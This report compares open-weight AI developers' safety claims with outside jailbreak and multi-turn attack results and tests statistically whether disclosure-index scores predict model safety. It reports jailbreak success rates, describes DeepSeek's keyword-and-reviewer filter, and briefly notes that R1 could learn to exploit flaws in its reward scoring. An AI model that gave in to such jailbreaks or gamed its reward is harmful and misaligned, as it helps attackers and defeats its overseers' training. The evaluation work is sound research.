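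FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, measured V4 Pro's refusals directly. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes sending the model requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It refused all the direct requests. The researchers then tried three jailbreaks, which succeeded in 100%, 99.6% and 99.6% of cases. The success rate was at least 98% on every subject.

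The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Jailbreaks had often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, but Struppek and colleagues found little sign of that in V4 Pro.

One of the three jailbreaks was already public. It was created for DeepSeek-V3.2 and worked on V4 Pro without changes. DeepSeek may not have tested V4 against it, or may have known about the weakness and released the model anyway. Outsiders can't tell which, because DeepSeek published no jailbreak results.

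FAR.AI ran its tests through DeepSeek's official service instead of downloading the weights. If DeepSeek filters that service, the weights alone might refuse fewer than 100% of direct requests. The jailbreak results probably still apply to the weights, because a filter would have made the attacks harder. Struppek and colleagues don't state how many requests they sent or who judged the answers, so another team couldn't repeat the test exactly.

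DeepSeek made no safety claim to compare with FAR.AI's results. But the results show that a high refusal rate doesn't mean a model will resist jailbreaks. DeepSeek could have tested V4 on direct requests like FAR.AI's and truthfully published a refusal rate of 100%, even though the model complied almost every time someone used a jailbreak.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek made claims about R1 that outsiders can compare with their own results. After releasing the model, it added a safety report to its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The report covers public benchmarks, DeepSeek's own test sets, several languages and jailbreaks.

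According to the paper, DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe". A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used its safety and helpfulness reward models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because it had found that with more steps using them, R1 might learn to exploit flaws in the scoring.

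DeepSeek's own service has an additional risk control system. It first compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If there is a match, it sends the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with 11 safety standards. V3 reviews the conversation, and the system then decides whether to retract it.

DeepSeek tested R1 with and without this risk control system. It rated the safety of R1 by itself as "moderate", comparable to the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. With the system, it rated R1's safety as "superior" and reported that resistance to jailbreaks in particular had improved. DeepSeek also acknowledged that jailbreaks could make R1 produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives.

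Outsiders can check R1's "moderate" safety rating fairly well, because DeepSeek used six public benchmarks and HELM Safety uses five of them. R1's HELM Safety average of 0.87, slightly below Llama 4 Maverick's, is consistent with the rating. But R1 scored only 0.47 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, so the rating describes its average performance accurately but not its performance on every benchmark.

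DeepSeek's comparison of R1 with GPT-4o also wasn't between the two models alone. DeepSeek explains that its results for other companies' models include those companies' filters, so it compared R1 without risk control to GPT-4o with whatever filters OpenAI used. This probably put R1 at a disadvantage.

Other researchers disagree about how R1 handles harmful requests without a jailbreak. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's language models were robust against direct harmful queries but easy to jailbreak. The choice of prompts could explain the difference, since R1's HELM scores vary widely between tests.

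Both studies found R1 less safe than DeepSeek-V3. But DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model, not from the finished V3, and trained it extensively in reasoning, so the difference doesn't show that R1's safety training failed. To measure the effect of that training, a tester would need to compare R1 with the checkpoint from just before its final training stage.

Outside testing supports DeepSeek's admission that R1 is vulnerable to jailbreaks. According to *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), a Cisco division and the University of Pennsylvania tested R1 on 50 HarmBench prompts and reported an attack success rate of 100%. With so few prompts, the true rate could be a little lower. If it were 95%, all 50 prompts would still succeed in about one of every 13 such tests.

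NIST's figure of 94% under a common jailbreak is for R1-0528, a later release, so it can't confirm or refute DeepSeek's results for the original R1. It does suggest that the weakness remained after an update, and FAR.AI's results suggest that it was still present in V4.

Someone who has only the weights can't check the "superior" rating. DeepSeek published the full instructions it gives V3 for reviewing conversations, so others can copy that step. But it gives only a general description of the keyword list that determines which conversations V3 reviews. DeepSeek recommends that companies offering R1 build a similar system, and the rating doesn't apply to their service until they do.

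### OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-20b, is useful for comparison because outside testers compared their results with the developer's. Chang and colleagues at Cisco wrote that their results "aligned closely with OpenAI's own evaluations". They cite the jailbreak section of OpenAI's model card, which gives refusal scores between 0.960 and 0.982.

If every response that isn't a refusal counts as a successful attack, OpenAI's scores imply success rates between 1.8% and 4.0%. Cisco's single-turn rate was 6.35% (65 of 1,024 prompts), with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. Cisco's rate is somewhat higher, but the two teams used different prompts and Cisco counted more kinds of failure, so the results can fairly be called roughly consistent.

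Cisco's test is only a loose reproduction, because its prompts are private and Cisco doesn't specify whether it tested each model through an online interface or a local copy. The agreement is still encouraging, because a developer can train a model to resist the attacks in a well-known public test, but OpenAI couldn't have trained gpt-oss-20b on Cisco's private prompts, and the model resisted most of them.

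The multi-turn result doesn't support Cisco's judgment. In multi-turn conversations, attacks on gpt-oss-20b succeeded 39.66% of the time, about ten times the highest rate implied by OpenAI's card. Chance can't explain the gap. Even if Cisco had only about 62 conversations per model, the margin of error would be about 12 points, and the rate would still be at least 27%. Each of the five attack strategies succeeded more than 36% of the time.

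The single-turn rate is also a poor guide to how a model will do in a conversation where the attacker keeps trying. Microsoft's Phi-4 had the same single-turn rate as gpt-oss-20b, but its multi-turn rate was 54.20%. OpenAI's refusal scores are therefore true, but they are a good guide only to what happens when an attacker sends one message.

Compared with the five families, gpt-oss-20b still did well. Only the very small Gemma model had a lower multi-turn rate, and none had a lower single-turn rate. A figure OpenAI published held up reasonably well when outsiders tested the model in similar conditions. These documents contain no comparable outside check of a safety figure from any of the five developers.

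### Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral

Meta's statement that Llama 3.3 puts developers "in the driver seat to tailor safety" implies that the weights alone aren't meant to provide all the protection. Cisco's multi-turn attack success rate of 87.0% is consistent with that. The statement is true, but it sounds like an offer to adjust a model that is already safe. A company that adds no protections gets a model that persistent attackers can usually break.

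It also suggests that developers can make Llama safe enough for their purposes, which Cisco didn't test. Meta reported that its Llama Guard filter roughly halved Llama 3's compliance with requests for help with cyberattacks. If the filter also halved the success rate of Cisco's multi-turn attacks on Llama 3.3, more than 40% would still succeed. Repeating Cisco's test with Llama Guard switched on would show whether the filter does better than that.

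Cisco quotes Google's statement that Gemma 3's risk of misuse is at a "low risk level". In Cisco's multi-turn test, attacks on the 1-billion-parameter version succeeded 25.9% of the time, the lowest rate of the eight models. In Bugaud's test, the 27-billion-parameter version complied with 44.3% of direct harmful requests. Someone could cite the first result to support Google's statement and the second to dispute it. Outsiders can't check the quoted phrase because it doesn't specify a model size, a test or a threshold. They could test a claim such as "Gemma 3 27B complies with fewer than 10% of HarmBench requests".

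Outsiders have even less to check for Alibaba's Qwen3. According to Chang and colleagues, its technical report doesn't address safety or security at all. Alibaba's usage policy sets rules for users but makes no claim about how the model will respond when someone breaks them. There is therefore no safety claim to compare with Cisco's attack success rates for Qwen3.

Mistral states that Large 2 "does not have any moderation mechanisms", yet 78% of Cisco's single-turn attacks on the model failed. The statement may be accurate about separate filters, but the model itself evidently resists many harmful requests. A reader could easily take the statement to mean that the model answers everything, so, unusually, the developer's description makes the model look less safe than it is.

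Chang and colleagues suggest that the missing moderation explains why multi-turn attacks on Large 2 worked so much better than single-turn ones. This is doubtful because Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 had similar gaps, about 70 and 73 percentage points against Mistral's 71, and Cisco doesn't quote a similar warning for either.

### How the claims sort

| Model | Developer's claim | Outside result | Verdict |
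|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.1% on GPQA-Diamond | 90% | Reproduced |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Reasoning close to that of leading closed models | Similar to a model about eight months old on CAISI's benchmarks | True but narrower than it sounds |
| DeepSeek V4 | Removes as much personal information as possible from training data | None | Uncheckable |
| DeepSeek V4 | No claim about refusals or jailbreaks | 100% of direct requests blocked; 98–100% attack success | Uncheckable |
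| DeepSeek-R1 | "Moderate" safety without risk control | 0.87 on average in HELM, but 0.47 on HarmBench | True but narrower than it sounds |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jailbreaks can produce dangerous content | 100% attack success on 50 prompts; 94% compliance for R1-0528 | Reproduced |
| DeepSeek-R1 | "Superior" safety with risk control | None | Uncheckable |
| gpt-oss-20b | Refusal scores of 0.960–0.982 against jailbreaks | 6.35% attack success in one turn; 39.66% over several turns | True but narrower than it sounds |
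| Llama 3.3 70B | Developers can tailor safety | 87.0% multi-turn attack success | True but narrower than it sounds |
| Gemma 3 | "Low risk level" for misuse | 25.9% multi-turn attack success (1B); 44.3% compliance with direct requests (27B) | Uncheckable |
| Qwen3-32B | No safety claim | 12.7% and 86.2% attack success | Uncheckable |
| Mistral Large 2 | No moderation mechanisms | 78% of single-turn attacks failed; 92.8% of multi-turn attacks succeeded | True but narrower than it sounds |

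Outside tests contradicted none of the claims, but this is weak evidence that developers describe their models accurately. To contradict a claim, an outsider needs a specific figure, such as a refusal score of 0.960, and enough detail to repeat the test. Descriptions like "moderate" and "low risk level" are compatible with almost any result.

Counting contradictions would therefore be a poor way to compare developers. A developer that published 20 precise safety figures and had two contradicted by outside tests would rank below one that published none, as was apparently the case with Alibaba for Qwen3.

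## Testing whether disclosure scores predict behavior across developers

Checking individual claims can't show whether developers that disclose more release safer models, because the developers that disclose least make almost no claims to check. A rank correlation can include these developers, since one that publishes nothing ranks last on disclosure.

None of the works discussed here correlates disclosure scores with measured model behavior. Wan and colleagues compare Index scores with facts about the companies, such as whether they sell mainly to businesses, where they are headquartered, and whether they signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article in a Brazilian business magazine, points out that a model can perform well while its developer discloses little, or the reverse, but it doesn't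 show how often disclosure and behavior match. All the correlations below are original calculations from published scores.

### Spearman's correlation by hand

Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference between each developer's disclosure rank and its safety rank. For n developers, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of the squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)).

The table does this for the Index totals and Cisco's multi-turn attacks. Rank 1 means the most disclosure or the lowest attack success rate.

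| Developer | Index total | Disclosure rank | Multi-turn attack success | Safety rank | Difference | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 41 | 1 | 25.9% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 79.7% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 31 | 3 | 87.0% | 4 | -1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 4 | 86.2% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | 5 | 92.8% | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared rank differences add up to 2. With five developers, n × (n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/120 = +0.9.

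This correlation of 0.9 is weaker evidence that disclosure predicts safety than it looks, because with only five developers a correlation this high can arise by chance. Five developers can be ranked by safety in 120 orders, all equally likely if disclosure has nothing to do with safety. One order matches the disclosure order exactly, and four differ from it only by swapping two neighbors, so five orders give +0.9 or more. Another five give -0.9 or less. The probability of a correlation at least this strong in either direction is 10 in 120, or about 8%. Researchers usually want less than 5%, which five developers can reach only with a perfect match or a perfect reversal (2 in 120).

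### Other tests and other indicators

Cisco's single-turn attacks give a much weaker result. Alibaba ranked fourth for disclosure but had the safest model, while DeepSeek ranked second for disclosure and had the fourth safest. The squared rank differences add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 84/120 = +0.3. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur in 82 of the 120 possible orders. Bugaud's direct requests on seven subjects give a correlation of +0.2.

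The Index total includes many points that have nothing to do with safety, so the ten indicators on risks and mitigations should predict behavior better. Google earned three of these ten points, DeepSeek two, Meta and Mistral one each, and Alibaba none. Meta and Mistral share third and fourth place, so each gets a rank of 3.5. The shortcut formula is slightly off when there are ties, so the figures below use the ordinary correlation between the ranks. The last row adds the five downstream indicators on mitigations.

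| Disclosure measure | Cisco, multi-turn | Cisco, single-turn | Bugaud, direct requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index total (100 indicators) | +0.90 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| Risks and mitigations (10) | +0.67 | -0.21 | -0.31 |
| The same ten plus downstream mitigations (15) | +0.11 | -0.05 | 0.00 |

The correlations fall in every column when the ten safety indicators replace the total score. If safety disclosure predicted safe behavior, they should rise. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because the developers scored a combined seven points on the ten indicators, and one point can change their order. But the drop makes it hard to argue that the +0.9 correlation comes from what the developers disclosed about safety.

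The drop to +0.11 comes mostly from DeepSeek, which falls to joint last for disclosure even though its model remains second safest in the multi-turn test.

### The models behind the +0.9

The Index scored one model per company and Cisco attacked another, in almost every case.

| Developer | Model the Index scored | Model Cisco attacked | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 (closed) | Gemma-3-1B | No |
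| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek V3.1 | No |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | No |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Qwen3-32B | Same family |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 (closed) | Mistral Large 2 | No |

We therefore can't tell from the +0.9 whether the documents published with a model predict how that model behaves. At most, it suggests that companies have lasting habits, so a company that is open about its flagship model also tends to release safer models in general.

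Even that reading depends heavily on Google and Mistral. Cisco may have held only about 62 multi-turn conversations with each model, too few to rank DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama reliably. If Gemma stays first and Mistral last, the correlation could be anywhere from +0.6 to +1.0, depending on the order of the other three. It stays high because Google is first in both rankings and Mistral is last in both. Those are also the two developers whose Index scores are based on closed models. Without them, the correlation among the remaining three is +0.5 in the multi-turn test and -1.0 in the single-turn test.

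The correlation also depends on which edition of the Index is used. In the 2024 edition, Meta scored 60, Mistral 55 and Google 47. That edition scored Mistral on the open-weight Mistral 7B and came out two months before Mistral Large 2, the model Cisco attacked, so it is closer in time to that model than the 2025 edition is. For these three developers, the 2024 scores correlate with multi-turn safety at -0.5, and the 2025 scores at +1.0.

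Wan and colleagues replaced or revised most of the indicators between the two editions and kept only nine unchanged, so part of the reordering comes from changes to the Index and the rest from the companies. Whatever the share of each, a company habit strong enough to predict the safety of its models should be visible for more than one year.

### Matching the models more closely

Stanford's AIR-Bench offers a better match for the three companies whose flagships are open-weight. The Future of Life Institute lists AIR-Bench results for Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Qwen 3. The match is imperfect because the Qwen model is the July 2025 update and the tested copies of Llama and Qwen were compressed.

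DeepSeek scored highest on the Index, followed by Meta and then Alibaba, but their order on AIR-Bench is reversed. The correlation between the two is -1.0, and it is the same when calculated with the ten indicators.

Three developers can be ranked in only six orders, so an exact reversal would occur by chance one time in six. DeepSeek also led Meta by only one Index point. The -1.0 is as weak a reason to believe that disclosure makes models worse as the +0.9 is to believe that it makes them better. But it does show that the apparent relationship can disappear or reverse when the disclosure score and the test cover roughly the same model.

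Adding the closed models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI turns the correlation positive again:

| Developer | Index total | Disclosure rank | AIR-Bench score | Safety rank | Square of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 0.74 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 0.93 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 0.48 | 6 | 4 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 0.71 | 5 | 0 |
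| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.79 | 3 | 9 |
| xAI | 14 | 7 | 0.40 | 7 | 0 |

The squared rank differences for the seven developers add up to 22, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − (6 × 22)/(7 × 48), or about +0.61. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur one time in six. Using the ten indicators instead of the total gives a correlation of +0.67.

HELM Safety, Stanford's average of five safety tests, gives similar results for the six of these developers that have scores. The averages listed by the Future of Life Institute have a correlation of +0.70 with the Index totals and +0.88 with the ten indicators. The developers are nearly the same and most of the tested models are too, so this isn't independent confirmation.

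These figures best support the claim that disclosure scores predict behavior, particularly because the safety indicators predict it better than the total scores do here. They reflect a real difference between the companies at the extremes. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned seven of the ten points, partly by publishing risk results, and their models did best on both benchmarks. xAI earned no points, and its model did worst.

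The evidence is less useful for open-weight releases because Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI raise the correlation. Outsiders could reach their tested models only through online services, where filters may have improved the results. The Index also scored different versions (Claude 4, o3 and Grok 3) from those used in the benchmarks (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4).

### A high correlation that is partly circular

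The highest correlation across nine developers, +0.82, is between the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades for "Information Sharing" and "Current Harms". Anthropic has the best grade in both (B+ and B-), and Mistral is among the worst in both (D- and F).

The same reviewers gave both grades, so comparing them isn't a good test of whether disclosure predicts behavior. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers worked largely from public policies, research, reporting and the companies' own disclosures, and from a survey that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer. A company that publishes little therefore gives them less reason to grade it well on anything, including how it handles current harms. The benchmark scores behind some of these grades are better evidence of how the models behave than the grades are.

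### What five developers can't show

The five developers' Index totals range from 18 to 41, while the totals for all 13 companies range from 14 to 95. The narrower range makes a real relationship harder to detect. Even if a company with 95 points released much safer models than one with 18, the expected difference between companies with 26 and 31 would be small, and differences in model size or release date could easily outweigh it.

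Testing IBM's Granite and AI21 Labs' Jamba would therefore be more informative than testing a model from another company with a middling score. Both are open-weight. IBM scored 95 on the Index, the most of any company, with nine of the ten points on risks and mitigations, while AI21 Labs scored 66, with six of the ten. IBM also published safety figures that outsiders could try to reproduce, such as 0.86 for violence on a benchmark called ATTAQ, where higher is safer. Wan and colleagues quote those figures for Granite 3.0 but scored Granite 3.3, so anyone trying to reproduce them would need to match them to the right release.

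Choosing a test after seeing the results is a separate problem. The table compares three disclosure measures with three tests, giving nine correlations from -0.31 to +0.90, and someone who wanted to prove a point could report only the one that supports it. Suppose a researcher tries three unrelated tests on five developers, and disclosure has no connection with the results of any test. The probability that at least one correlation reaches 0.9 in either direction is 1 − (110/120)³, or about 23%, compared with 8% for a single test. Cisco's and Bugaud's tests aren't fully unrelated, so the 23% is only approximate.

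Each test also involves choices that can change the correlation, such as which version of a model represents a developer. Scores on Giskard's test of whether models warn users about risky behavior have a correlation of +0.5 with the Index totals if DeepSeek is represented by the March 2025 version of V3, but exactly zero if it is represented by the original V3.

The surest remedy is to include more developers. If the true correlation is 0.5, which would be high enough to be useful, a study needs about ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ 0.549)² + 3 = 29 developers to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level, the 0.84 from the 80% chance, and 0.549 is the Fisher transformation of 0.5. The formula is for ordinary correlations, and a rank correlation needs one or two more developers. If the true correlation is 0.3, a study needs about 85.

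No edition of the Index has scored nearly enough developers for this test. The 2025 edition scored 13, and even the 23 that the team contacted would have been too few. A study of 13 developers would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between disclosure scores and behavior only if the true correlation were at least about 0.7. With five developers, it would have to be at least about 0.96.

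### Cisco's explanation of its results

Chang and colleagues don't use the Index, but their inference that a lab's priorities help explain its model's resistance to attack is a similar prediction. One could test it by comparing the four developers they credit with steps against malicious fine-tuning (Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with the three they describe as silent on safety (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral).

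The averages seem to support a link between disclosure and behavior. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 86.2% of the time against the models of the three developers classed as silent, and 51.7% of the time against the other four. Of the 35 ways to pick three of these seven models, only three give an average of at least 86.2%, so a gap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. For single-turn attacks, the averages are 17.6% for the silent developers' models and 11.2% for the others, and the corresponding probability is 11%.

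Llama 3.3 is an exception. Meta is one of the four developers that described safeguards, and it has published long documents on Llama's safety, but attacks on Llama 3.3 succeeded 87.0% of the time, which is above the average for developers that described no safeguards.

Chang and colleagues deal with this by describing Llama as a model that focuses on capabilities and leaves safety to the developers who build on it. In one passage, then, they count Meta among the companies that described safeguards, and in another among those that left safety to others. If Meta moves to the silent group, the averages become 86.4% and 39.9%, and this is the only one of the 35 possible groupings that separates the models so well. The fit improves because Llama did badly. If evaluators can reclassify a developer after seeing its model's results, they will nearly always find that developers' priorities explain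 them.

Model size is a competing explanation. Of the seven models, the three that resisted attacks best were Gemma with 1 billion parameters, Phi-4 with 14 billion and gpt-oss-20b with about 20 billion. The other four, which were easily attacked, all have at least 32 billion, so size separates the two groups without any need to reclassify Meta.

Cisco's eighth model, GLM-4.5-Air, supports a link between disclosure and behavior. It has 106 billion parameters, but multi-turn attacks on it succeeded only 48.4% of the time. Its developer, Z.ai, had reported results on safety benchmarks and admitted "room for improvement" in some categories. Counting Z.ai with the four developers that described safeguards lowers their average attack success rate to 51.0% and the probability of such a gap arising by chance to about 5%. Across all eight models, the correlation between size and attack success is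 +0.62, so size doesn't fully explain the differences either.

Cisco also didn't test what the developers described. Steps against malicious fine-tuning are meant to stop someone from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, but Cisco didn't fine-tune any of the models. A model could give in or hold out over ten turns of conversation regardless of how well its developer had guarded against fine-tuning.

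Cisco's inference may be right, since a company that cares about safety probably trains its models differently. But the eight models it tested vary in size, age and developer at once, so its results can't separate the effects of these factors.

### A study that could answer the question

A better study would select model releases instead of companies, taking one open-weight release from each of at least 30 developers. The releases would be published within about a year of each other and be similar in size, say 20 to 40 billion parameters. Restricting size and date in advance is easier than adjusting for them later, because 30 results can't support many statistical adjustments.

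Finding 30 developers means going beyond the Index. Microsoft, Nvidia, Cohere and Baidu declined to take part in 2025, and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) didn't reply, but all five have released open-weight models with public documents that researchers can score without the companies' help. Researchers should collect the documents themselves for every developer, because companies that prepared their own reports for the Index scored about twice as high on average as those whose reports the Index team prepared.

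Testing several releases from each developer only partly makes up for having too few developers. If the safety results of one developer's releases had a correlation of 0.6, 60 releases from 15 developers, four from each, would be worth only about 60 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.6), or 21, independent ones. Models built on another developer's model or trained on its answers cause the same problem. For example, a distilled DeepSeek model built on Qwen isn't fully independent of either family.

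Two readers would then code each release with the eight questions for recording a developer's safety disclosures, using only documents that were public on the day the weights came out. They shouldn't know how the models did in any test. They should separately record any admission that the developer did no safety work, because there is no reason to expect such an admission to go with a safer model.

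A different team would download the weights and run all the models with the same settings and without a guard model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models had good ratings under normal use on AILuminate, an industry safety benchmark, but that every model tested with jailbreaks became less safe. The team should therefore measure direct requests, single-turn jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks separately, with new prompts that no developer could have trained on.

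The multi-turn test should include at least 400 conversations per model, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points when half the attacks succeed. People should check a sample of the judge's decisions and record whether successful attacks produced anything useful. The test should also include harmless requests to measure needless refusals.

Before running any tests, the researchers should publish which disclosure score and which outcome they will use to decide the question. The multi-turn attack success rate would be a reasonable outcome to choose, because it separates the models most clearly. They can report all other results as secondary. They should also repeat the calculation with each developer left out in turn, to check that the result doesn't depend on any one of them.

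Even this study would leave much uncertainty. If it found a correlation of 0.5 across 30 developers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.73. If it found 0.1, a true correlation of 0.4 would still be possible. A clear positive result would justify treating disclosure as a modest sign of safety. A result near zero would rule out a strong relationship, and a buyer choosing between two models would do better to look at outside tests than at the length of the documents.

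## Telling safety work apart from the capacity to write documents

A correlation across 30 developers would show whether fuller disclosure goes with safer models, but not why. The developers that publish most may do more safety work, or they may just have more people to write documents and get them through legal review. Since the early 1980s, economists and accountants have studied the similar problem of what outsiders can conclude when a company publishes favorable facts about itself or publishes nothing.

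### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out why buyers might treat silence as bad news. Suppose every developer knows its model's safety score, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, publishing is free and nobody can lie. If all developers stay silent, buyers assume each model scores the average, 50. Every developer with a score above 50 then gains by publishing. Buyers now assume a silent developer's model scores about 25, so developers with scores between 25 and 50 publish too. This continues until buyers treat silence as a score of zero.

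Robert Verrecchia added a cost of publishing in 1983. If publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points, in lawyers' time or in facts that help competitors, only developers above 20 publish. Those that stay silent average 10, and a developer with exactly 20 ends up with 10 whether or not it publishes. If the cost is 30 points, the cutoff rises to 60, and the silent group includes developers of some fairly safe models.

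In 1985 Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that every company has something to publish. If half the developers never ran the test and can't prove it, a developer with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. With the same spread of scores, developers that ran the test publish only results above about 41, and buyers treat a developer that publishes nothing as if it had scored about 41. Röttger faced this problem with Mistral 7B because he couldn't tell whether Mistral had run no safety evaluations or had kept them private.

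All three models assume that published facts are true. If buyers can't check them, a careless developer can publish the same claims as a careful one. For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publication alone can't justify trust in AI companies. Public information rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. The paper calls for independent auditors to see the confidential records.

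Open weights solve part of this problem, because anyone can rerun a refusal test on the released model. Grossman and Milgrom's argument should therefore apply better to open-weight developers than to closed ones. Yet the Index scored three of the five developers on open-weight models, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and none earned the point for publishing a risk evaluation at release. Perhaps buyers don't penalize developers for saying little about safety, since Alibaba discloses little about Qwen's and Qwen models are still among the most downloaded on Hugging Face.

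### What companies' pollution reports showed

Accounting researchers have tested these ideas on pollution because the US government's Toxics Release Inventory provides a measure of environmental performance separate from companies' annual reports. In *The Relation Between Environmental Performance and Environmental Disclosure*, Dennis Patten (2002) compared the 1988 toxic releases of 131 US companies, adjusted for size, with the environmental content of their 1990 annual reports, and found that companies with higher releases for their size disclosed more.

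In *Revisiting the Relation Between Environmental Performance and Environmental Disclosure*, Peter Clarkson and colleagues (2008) found the opposite, that cleaner companies disclosed more. They scored the voluntary disclosures that 191 companies in five of the most polluting US industries made in their environmental reports and on their websites for 2003.

The most likely reason for the difference is that the studies counted different things as disclosure. A heavy polluter has more cleanup costs and lawsuits to explain in its annual report, and more critics to reassure. Clarkson and colleagues gave most of their points to "hard" disclosures, such as emissions figures, which a heavy polluter can't easily imitate. They gave few points to "soft" claims, such as a stated commitment to the environment. The samples also differed in industry and were 13 years apart, so the scoring may not explain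 everything.

Counting safety words in model cards is closer to Patten's method, and a developer could score higher because it has more problems to discuss. The Index's points for published risk results are closer to Clarkson's hard disclosures. But five of the seven points that the five developers earned on risks and mitigations were for lists, which any developer can write. The five developers earned almost no points for anything hard to imitate, so their Index scores couldn't show whether Clarkson's finding also holds for AI.

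### Where the two explanations differ

Some observations should come out differently depending on whether disclosure reflects safety work or documentation capacity.

| Observation | If disclosure reflects safety work | If it reflects documentation capacity |
|---|---|---|
| A company writes its own Index report | Little change in its safety points, because its results are already public | A higher score with no change to the model |
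| A company's score falls between editions | Its newer models do worse in outside tests | Its newer models do about as well as before |
| A company gets the top score | Its model is clearly safer than others of the same size | Its model has no particular advantage |
| A company adds documents after release | The earlier silence meant that it had done little | The earlier silence hid work it had already done |

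### Who wrote the reports

Of the five developers, only Google and Meta wrote their own reports for the 2025 Index. Across all 13 companies, the seven that wrote their own averaged 54 points, and the six whose reports the Index team compiled averaged 25.

Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in openness. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that require a company to have published something the team could find, such as terms of use or model weights. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5. This is thin evidence, because all 13 companies earned two of the six. The published results imply that most of the remaining gap comes from two indicators, which cover guidance for responsible use and whether users can see a model's intermediate reasoning.

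Companies that wrote their own reports gained the most on the upstream indicators, such as those on data and computing power. Only these companies earned a point on 59% of the upstream indicators, compared with 17% of the indicators on the model itself. A company writing its own report can, for example, disclose its organization chart, which outsiders are unlikely to find.

On the ten indicators for risks and mitigations, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 5.0 points, while those whose reports the team wrote averaged 1.7. Anthropic was in the second group and earned seven points, although it did discuss its scores with the team. The other five companies in that group earned three points between them. Evidently, a developer that routinely publishes its safety results doesn't need to write its own report to get credit for them, which favors the safety-work explanation for these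 ten indicators.

Companies' replies to their first scores raised totals by almost 10 points on average, and AI21 Labs' by 19, which suggests that the scores reflect the capacity to write documents. The companies were clarifying their disclosures for models that the Index had already selected, so the increase measures how well they explained themselves. Of the six companies with team-written reports, Wan and colleagues name only Anthropic and DeepSeek as having taken part at this stage. If Alibaba had replied and gained the average amount, it would have finished with about 36 points, ahead of DeepSeek and Meta.

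A company's capacity to write documents isn't the same as its size. Wan and colleagues divide the companies into six established technology firms and seven startups. The established firms' final totals average 41.0 and the startups' average 40.4. One company declined to take part because its team was too busy. But Google said in its response to the Index that it doesn't publicly disclose the information for 30 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon said the same for 33. Google's reasons included trade secrets and the risk that attackers would tamper with its training data. Companies of this size have people who could write the answers, so these gaps reflect a decision to withhold the information.

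### Meta's and Mistral's lower scores

Mistral's score on the Index fell by 37 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions, and Meta's fell by 29. But 55 of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition were new.

Mistral's fall in score is almost impossible to interpret because the company wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and the scored model changed from the open-weight Mistral 7B to the closed Medium 3. Mistral lost 15 points on upstream indicators alone, where self-written reports raise scores most.

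Meta's fall is more informative because Meta wrote its own report both times. The new indicators can't fully explain the fall, since IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. Meta also stopped publishing some information. Its technical report on Llama 2 listed the categories of behavior that Meta restricted, including help with terrorism, encouragement of self-harm and unqualified medical advice, but Meta published no similar list for Llama 4.

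Meta's disclosure score roughly halved, but its models' handling of plain harmful requests hardly changed. If the lower score meant less safety work, Llama 4 should do worse than earlier Llama models in outside tests. On Stanford's version of HarmBench, where 1 is the safest score, Kaiyom and colleagues measured 0.64 for Llama 3 70B in 2024, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists 0.66 for Llama 4 Maverick. The comparison is inexact because the disclosures Meta reported in 2024 concerned Llama 2.

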